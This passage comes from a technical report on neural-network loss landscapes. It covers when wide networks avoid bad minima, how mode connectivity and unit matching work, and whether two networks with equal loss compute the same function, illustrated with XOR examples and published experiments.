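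Their experiments fitted real data with networks far smaller than the theorem requires. The networks used ReLU units and squared loss, with the classes divided into two groups. A network with 89 hidden units classified all 70,000 MNIST images correctly, and one with 16 did the same for 50,000 CIFAR images. A network with 105 units had an error of 0.1% on 1.28 million shrunken ImageNet images. In each case, the number of input weights was close to the number of images. For the CIFAR data, the theorem's condition requires about 223,000 units, more than the number of images. The condition is meant for the limit of large n, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem about networks of the size tested.

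The proof does not cover minima at kinks, where the input to some ReLU unit is exactly zero. The researchers trained networks on Gaussian data, 30 times at each of several widths, to see whether runs ended at such points. They did not, since the input closest to zero ended between 0.001 and 1 in size. The loss ended between 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻⁷, whereas some error always remained in the work of Yun and colleagues.

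Training could still fail often even if bad cells take up little volume. Soudry and Hoffer point out that a bad minimum in a tiny cell could have a very large basin of attraction, because runs that start in other cells may end there. They mention other convex losses as a possible extension of their result but prove nothing for cross-entropy.

### Copies of narrower networks

Wide networks also inherit stationary points from narrow ones. As in the teacher–student setting, splitting a unit leaves the gradient at zero. Here the copies keep the unit's input weights and share its output weight. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, count the results. A stationary point with r distinct units turns into

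G(r, h) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^h, with i running from 1 to r,

separate flat sets of stationary points in a network with h units. This is the number of ways to assign h units to r originals so that every original gets at least one. A stationary point of a three-unit network therefore has 36 such sets of copies with four units and 55,980 with ten.

Copies of a saddle with a downward-curving direction are also saddles with such a direction. Copies of a local minimum can be saddles, as with the perpendicular teachers, or local minima, as in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*.

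Adding units also increases the number of flat pieces that make up the set of global minima. Suppose h* units are just enough for zero loss, and the solution with h* units is unique apart from their order. If h* is large and the network has one extra unit, each stationary point of a network with h* − 1 units has about h*/4 times as many sets of copies as there are flat pieces. With many extra units, the flat pieces far outnumber the sets of copies, provided the narrower networks don't have too many stationary points.

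Şimşek and colleagues link this to experiments with a four-unit teacher and 50 random starts. Students with five units reached a global minimum in only some runs, while students with 45 units always did. But the counts only weakly explain the failures with five units. A stationary point of a three-unit network has 150 sets of copies in a five-unit one, while the global minima form 360 pieces. The flat sets also have zero volume, so their number doesn't determine how many starts lead to them.

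The theorems require a smooth activation, so they exclude ReLU, for which rescaling creates further copies. The copying still works for ReLU away from the kinks, and for cross-entropy. The count of global minima doesn't apply to cross-entropy without a weight penalty, because that loss never reaches zero at finite weights.

### When the data outnumber the units

Spurious valleys return if we fix the width and allow any amount of data. Venturi and colleagues prove that for every width there is a data distribution, with at least two inputs, on which a ReLU network with squared loss has arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. For any number M chosen in advance, a run that starts in such a valley ends at least M above the best loss, and from some starting points in the valley, the loss must first rise by at least M before the run can reach a global minimum. The valley has positive volume, so a random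 start can land in it. This result doesn't contradict the theorem for h ≥ n, because the distribution depends on the width.

If a network with h hidden units has random input weights and biases, and the target function is regular enough, training only the output layer brings the squared loss to within roughly 1/h of the lowest value any function could reach. A wide network therefore probably has a downward path from a random start to a low loss.

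*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) bounds how much the loss must rise on a path between any two networks, and it does cover cross-entropy. Each unit's input weight vector has length at most 1, and the loss includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute output weights. Any two networks with h units and penalised loss at most c can then be joined by a path on which that loss exceeds c by at most a constant times h^(−1/(d−1)), where d is the number of inputs, counting the bias, and is at least 2. The bound doesn't depend on the number of data points, but it shrinks slowly as units are added. With ten inputs and a bias, halving it takes 1,024 times as many units. Actual barriers can be much lower. In an experiment with Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, Baturin found paths that rose by at most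 0.00002 between 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 units.

### Infinitely many units

As the width goes to infinity, we can describe a network by how its weight is distributed over the possible directions of a hidden unit. The output is linear in this distribution, so a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, is also convex in it. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, use this description to prove that gradient flow reaches a global minimum in the infinite-width limit, provided that the flow converges and the starting distribution meets certain conditions.

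Intuitively, if the starting units cover every direction, some unit lies close to any direction that would reduce the loss. That unit then grows, so training can't stop while such a direction remains. A finite network has gaps between its units' directions, and when the starting weights are small, units can all move out of whole regions of directions before the loss has fallen much. This happens on Boursier and Flammarion's three-point dataset, where training from small weights fails at every finite width.

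The limit also doesn't show how many units would be enough. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang and colleagues criticise such results as largely non-quantitative and say they miss how bad minima disappear as a finite network grows. Şimşek and colleagues cite Chizat and Bach's own paper among the evidence that networks with few spare units reach a global minimum from only a small share of random starts.

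### The widths that small networks have

The conditions differ enough that it helps to see them together:

| Result | Width | Activation and data | Cross-entropy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spurious valleys (Venturi and colleagues) | h ≥ n | any continuous activation, any n points | yes |
| No bad basins (Li and colleagues) | h ≥ n | any continuous activation, points that differ in one coordinate | yes |
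| No spurious valleys with weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | h ≥ n + 1 | ReLU, any n points | yes |
| Few cells with bad minima (Karhadkar and colleagues) | h ≥ 2n log(n/ε) | ReLU, distinct points on a line | squared loss; partly carries over |
| Vanishing volume of bad cells (Soudry and Hoffer) | between about n(log n)⁴/d and n | ReLU or leaky ReLU, Gaussian inputs, n → ∞ | no, squared loss |
| Low barriers (Baturin) | any, with a bound that shrinks as h grows | ReLU with limited input weights, inputs with finite variance | yes |
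| Gradient flow reaches a global minimum (Chizat and Bach) | h → ∞ | conditions on the activation and the starting distribution | yes, under those conditions |

Only the last result is about training itself. Some proofs show that gradient descent converges for networks of finite width, but they can require enormous networks. Li and colleagues mention some for deep networks that need on the order of n¹⁰ units per layer, where n is the number of data points. With 1,000 data points, that is roughly 10³⁰ units per layer.

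Small networks are usually much narrower than even the condition h ≥ n requires. Guo and Barbu trained 64 or 128 units on 1,000 points, where the theorem about valleys needs about 1,000 units. Their restarts ended at clearly different losses, and no result in the table rules out spurious valleys at that width. Meeting a condition doesn't guarantee that training succeeds, either. Pilanci and Ergen trained eight-unit networks on five points, and SGD got stuck even though these networks had no spurious valleys. Predicting how often restarts disagree would require a bound on the share of random starts from which gradient descent fails at a given width. None of these theorems provides one for a small ReLU network with cross-entropy.

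## If two runs end at the same loss, have they found the same solution?

Two runs with equal loss may compute the same function or very different ones, and the loss on a straight line between their weights is a poor guide to which. Take this two-unit network for XOR, which is network C if c = 4:

f(x) = c·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + c·max(0, x₂ − x₁) − c/2

Swapping the network's two units gives a copy that computes the same function. At the midpoint between the network and its copy in weight space, each unit's input weights are the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is (0, 0). Both units then output zero, and f is −c/2 everywhere. For c = 10, the loss is about 0.007 at both ends and 2.5 at the midpoint, so a high barrier on the straight line between two solutions does not show that they differ.

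### Straight and curved paths

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss barrier on the straight line between their weights is close to zero. Papers define the barrier in slightly different ways. *BUMP* (2026) takes the highest loss on the line and subtracts the average of the two end losses. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtract the linear interpolation between the end losses at each point and take the largest difference. If the loss falls linearly from 0.347 at one end to 0 at the other, the barrier is 0.174 by the first definition and zero by the second. If the two runs end at the same loss, the definitions agree.

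Curved connectivity allows any continuous path, and the barrier is then the smallest rise that any path can achieve. In the example with c = 10, a bent path does much better than the straight line:

1. Reduce the output weight of unit 2 to zero while adjusting the output bias. The loss rises to 0.477, the best that one unit can do.
2. Move unit 2's input weights, which now have no effect, until they match those of unit 1.
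3. Shift the output weight from unit 1 to unit 2.
4. Move unit 1's input weights to where unit 2's were, and restore its output weight.

Every path between the two copies reaches a loss of at least 0.347. To swap the two units, the path must pass through weights that give some training point with label 0 an output at least as high as that of some point with label 1, and that pair alone adds at least 2 log 2 to the total loss. With a third unit, as shown earlier, the swap is possible without raising the loss.

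Rescaling can also create a barrier on the straight line between two networks that compute the same function. If we multiply the input weights of unit 1 in network A by 4 and divide its output weight by 4, the function stays the same. But halfway between the original and rescaled networks, the unit's input and output weights are all 2.5, so its contribution is 6.25/4 ≈ 1.56 times its original size. The network at that point misclassifies (1,1), and its loss is 0.68 instead of 0.127.

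Before comparing two small networks, it's safer to rescale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. Entezari and colleagues don't consider rescaling because they expect SGD to balance these weights, but gradient flow without weight decay keeps the imbalance Δⱼ constant. The units therefore become nearly balanced only if their weights grow far beyond their starting size.

### Matching the units

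A fair comparison also has to pair up the units. We can give each unit i of one network and unit j of the other a similarity score Sᵢⱼ, and look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is the assignment problem, the same one a manager faces when giving each worker one job. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe two simple scores:

- **Weights:** multiply the corresponding incoming and outgoing weights of the two units and add up the products.
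- **Activations:** multiply the two units' outputs on each training point and add up the products.

Standard algorithms solve the assignment problem exactly in polynomial time. Trying every ordering soon becomes impractical, since 16 units already have about 2 × 10¹³ orderings. Maximizing the weight score is a single assignment problem only for networks with one hidden layer. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that with more hidden layers, finding the best pairing is NP-hard, because the choice in each layer affects the scores in the next.

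In the XOR example, identical units have a weight score of 102 and opposite units have a score of 98, because the large output weights affect the score far more than the difference in direction does. After balancing, the scores are 28.3 and 0, so the right pairing is much easier to recognise. Once the units are matched, the two networks coincide and the barrier disappears.

Matching units doesn't remove the barrier between networks A and C. Both have a loss of 0.127, but the loss at the midpoint between them is 1.15 for either ordering of the units. Every curve connecting them also crosses a barrier, as the first section showed.

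Ainsworth and colleagues also built two perfect classifiers that can't be linearly connected, however their hidden units are reordered. Both networks have two hidden layers of two units each, and they apply the same two tests to the input in opposite orders. Ainsworth and colleagues argue that ordinary training avoids such pairs. On XOR, training doesn't avoid them entirely, since the successful two-unit networks trained by Theiss and colleagues belonged to two families with different functions.

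### Split units

Two networks that compute the same function can still have a loss barrier between them after their units are matched. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) studies this in the teacher–student setting with perpendicular teacher units and squared loss, but with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. At every global minimum, each student unit is either zero or points in the direction of one teacher unit, and the lengths of the student units that share a direction add up to 1.

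Suppose the teacher has two units, t₁ and t₂, and the student has three. One run ends at (½t₁, ½t₁, t₂) and another at (t₁, ½t₂, ½t₂). Both reproduce the teacher exactly. Any pairing of their units must match at least one t₁ unit from the first run with a t₂ unit from the second, and their average points between t₁ and t₂. With two inputs, the midpoint between the runs under the best pairing has a mean squared error of 0.0057, about 2% of the target's variance.

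A path with one bend avoids the barrier completely, because the loss is zero all along it. The path goes in a straight line from the first run's solution to (t₁, 0, t₂), then in another to (t₁, ½t₂, ½t₂).

This also explains how the matched barrier changes with width. If h = h*, all global minima are reorderings of each other, so matching reduces the barrier to zero. When h > h*, two runs may distribute the spare units differently among the teacher's units. Zhan and colleagues find that the barrier rises to a peak at h = 2h* and then falls in proportion to 1/√h. They assume that each spare unit is equally likely to join any teacher unit. From this assumption, I calculate that for a large teacher, about 26% of the units have no partner of the same type at h = 2h*, and about 17% at h = 10h*.

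### Matched barriers in trained networks

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, most solutions found by SGD have no barrier between them once the units are suitably reordered. Their experiments include ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy on four image datasets. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01 or after 3,000 passes through the data, so runs that could fit the data ended at nearly the same loss.

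Without matching, the barrier rose with width until the network was about wide enough to fit the training data, then fell. Its height also depended heavily on the task. With 1,024 units, the barrier (apparently measured as the increase in the share of training images misclassified) was 0.017 for MNIST, 0.49 for CIFAR-10 and 0.80 for CIFAR-100.

To match the units, they tried random changes to the ordering, kept those that lowered the barrier and sometimes accepted a worse one. On MNIST this gave:

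| Hidden units | Barrier after 10 search steps | After 1,000 | After 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.470 | 0.190 | 0.055 |
| 32 | 0.430 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| 64 | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.048 |

Even with 16 units, most of the original barrier came from their order. About five percentage points of training error remained, although the paper elsewhere describes the matched MNIST barriers as zero at every width. The remaining barrier was still shrinking when the search stopped, so a longer search might have removed more of it.

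They also trained networks with 4 to 64 units on MNIST from 100 starts and looked for the best ordering of units for every pair. They report the results only as histograms of the loss barrier, with a scale that runs to 80 before matching and to 30 afterwards. For the smallest networks, matching therefore helps but leaves some large barriers. Entezari and colleagues point out that their conjecture doesn't cover such networks.

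Their theorem covers networks at random initialization, not trained ones. It shows that the units of two such networks can be matched so that averaging the weights gives a network whose output is almost the average of the two outputs. The error shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)) for h hidden units and d inputs. Halving it takes 256 times as many units with two inputs, and more than 10⁴⁷³ times as many with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Zhan and colleagues' rate doesn't depend on d, and halving their barrier takes four times as many units.

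Ainsworth and colleagues found the clearest effect of width, though in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, two kinds of image classifier at their standard width still had barriers after matching. The barriers shrank as the networks became wider, and for one kind (ResNet20) they reached zero. The researchers list insufficient width first among the known failures of their method. They couldn't tell whether narrow networks have no good pairing or their algorithms failed to find one.

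With a single hidden layer, the algorithm is less likely to cause a remaining barrier, because it always finds the pairing with the closest weights, although that pairing doesn't always give the lowest barrier. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) reports that another matching method left a small barrier between two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10.

A barrier can also remain because averaging weakens units that are similar but not identical. If two input weight vectors of length 1 are 60° apart, their average has length 0.87, and if they point in opposite directions, their average is zero. *REPAIR* (2022) describes a general form of this problem, in which the activations of averaged networks vary too little from one input to another.

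Connecting a pair is also easier than connecting a whole set of runs. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence supports only a separate reordering of neurons for each pair, not one reordering per network that works for all pairs. In its experiments with three networks, the barriers fell as the networks got wider.

### Curved paths, from deep networks to shallow ones

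Experiments on deep image classifiers changed the common picture of minima as the bottoms of separate valleys. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained ten networks of each type from different starts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They placed a chain of intermediate networks on the line between two trained ones and moved each downhill, but only at right angles to the chain so it couldn't slide towards either end. They added more intermediate networks wherever the loss was high. The resulting paths had almost the same training loss throughout.

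Such a search gives only an upper bound on the barrier, since a path with a lower peak may exist. If it finds one path from A to B and another from B to C, joining them gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is the higher of the two peaks. Chemists draw a tree from such information, and Mehta and colleagues do the same for XOR. At each loss level, the tree groups the minima connected by paths that never exceed that level.

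The flat paths that Draxler and colleagues found may not exist in small networks. They suggest that large networks have enough parameters to make good predictions while much of the network changes. In a network with just enough units, the fit has to get worse while a unit changes. Draxler and colleagues also cite earlier work on networks with one hidden layer, which found high barriers with three hidden units and no barriers after more units were added.

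Baturin's theorem, introduced in the previous section, bounds the barrier between any pair of two-layer ReLU networks with penalised loss at most c, whether or not training could produce them. The proof constructs a path:

1. Stretch each active unit's input weights to length 1 and shrink its output weight to compensate. The function stays the same, and the penalty on the output weights can only fall.
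2. Find a group of units that point in nearly the same direction, which must exist if h is large. Transfer their output weights to one of them. This changes the function slightly and frees the others.
3. Use the freed units to build a small reference network whose penalised loss is below c, and shift the output weights gradually from the old units to the new ones. The loss can't exceed its higher end value here, because it is convex in the output weights.
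4. Do the same starting from the other network. Both paths end at the same reference network, so they can be joined.

Only the second step can raise the loss above c. The directions become more crowded as h grows, so the bound shrinks as h^(−1/(d−1)), where d is again the number of inputs plus one for the bias.

This rate holds only if c is above the lowest penalised loss that networks of any width can approach. For networks close to the optimum, the reference network has to grow with h, and the proven rate is only h^(−1/(d+1)). With two inputs and a bias, halving the bound then takes 16 times as many units instead of four times as many. The loss must also be convex with a bounded slope, which is true of cross-entropy but not of squared loss.

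Baturin tested this with Huber loss and cross-entropy on 384 data points, with d = 1, 2 or 4 and widths from 8 to 128. With Huber loss and at least 16 units, the penalised loss rose by a median of 0.048 and a maximum of 0.096 along straight lines without matching, but stayed almost constant along the best bent paths.

With cross-entropy, the results were less clear. For 360 pairs compared at the same loss level across widths, the best path rose by at most 0.0071, about 5% of that level. For another 360 pairs, judged against a stricter level that fell as wider networks fitted better, it rose by up to 0.10, about 80% of the level, with the worst case at 64 units. The search may have missed lower paths, so these pairs don't contradict the theorem, but they don't confirm its near-optimal rate for cross-entropy either.

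### Paths that training cannot take

Gradient descent can't necessarily follow a low-loss path between two solutions. As described earlier, gradient flow keeps each Δⱼ fixed, which can confine a network with one output to one of several separate pieces of weight space. Nurisso and colleagues show that with two or more outputs and two or more inputs, the set of weights with given values of Δⱼ is always connected. Each unit then has several outgoing weights, so the vector they form can turn gradually to the opposite direction without passing through zero.

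Their result is about the weights that training can reach, not the set of minima. Two solutions can lie in the same connected low-loss region but on different pieces of the reachable set, so no gradient-flow run goes from one to the other.

On XOR, a network can still fit the data well despite this separation, but the separation can determine which function it learns. Suppose both output weights start positive and can't change sign. Then f is convex, so f(½, ½) is at most the average of f(0,0) and f(1,1). If the run classifies all four points correctly, both of these values are negative, so the network assigns label 0 to the centre of the square. If both output weights start negative, f is concave, and a successful run assigns label 1 to the centre. Both runs can drive the loss to zero, but they always assign different labels to the centre.

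### Measuring disagreement

We can compare the functions by giving both networks the same inputs and recording how often they predict different classes and how far apart their probabilities are. A grid of inputs works for two-dimensional data. For images, researchers usually use test data. Reordering and rescaling don't affect the result, so we don't need to match units.

The XOR networks from the beginning of the report all have a loss of 0.127. Over the unit square, a direct calculation gives:

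| Pair | Share of the square with different labels | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| A and A reordered | 0 | none after matching |
| A and B | 11% | none on a straight line |
| A and C | 50% | remains on every path |

Network A assigns label 1 to three quarters of the square, and network C assigns it to one quarter. No training point lies in the half where they disagree.

Two classifiers with test error rates e₁ and e₂ can disagree on at most a share e₁ + e₂ of the test inputs. Ainsworth and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST until their training loss rounded to 0.0000. Their test errors lay between 1.29% and 1.46%, so any two disagreed on less than 3% of the test images. Their test losses varied more widely, from 0.111 to 0.153, so the networks differed in confidence despite equal training loss and similar accuracy.

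When the researchers matched the five networks and averaged their weights, the test loss dropped to 0.073, but the training loss rose to 0.014. The averaged network did worse on the training data than any of the five, even though they were wide.

The deep networks that Draxler and colleagues trained also made different mistakes. Any two minima shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images, even though paths of nearly constant training loss connected the minima. If two networks each had a 5% error rate and shared 70% of their errors, they would disagree on at least 3% of the test images. Networks can disagree much more on inputs unlike the training data, as the SGD and Adam networks did on digits with swapped colour patches.

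### The four senses in narrow and wide networks

How many of the four senses of "same" follow from equal loss depends on both the width and the data:

| Sense | Two units on XOR | Many spare units on a finite dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same loss | often fails | usually holds within a tolerance |
| Same weights up to symmetry | holds only if both runs find the same type of solution | rarely holds, since units can share their work in many ways |
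| Same function | can fail even when both losses tend to zero | can fail away from the training points |
| Same connected low-loss region | can fail even for a reordered copy | guaranteed for global minima with weight decay and h ≥ n + 1 |

The guarantee in the last row is the theorem of Kim and colleagues. It doesn't make the functions equal, as their two-point example shows.

The third row changes when data is unlimited. In the setting of Zhan and colleagues, every student network with zero loss computes the same function as the teacher, even when extra units make the weights differ.
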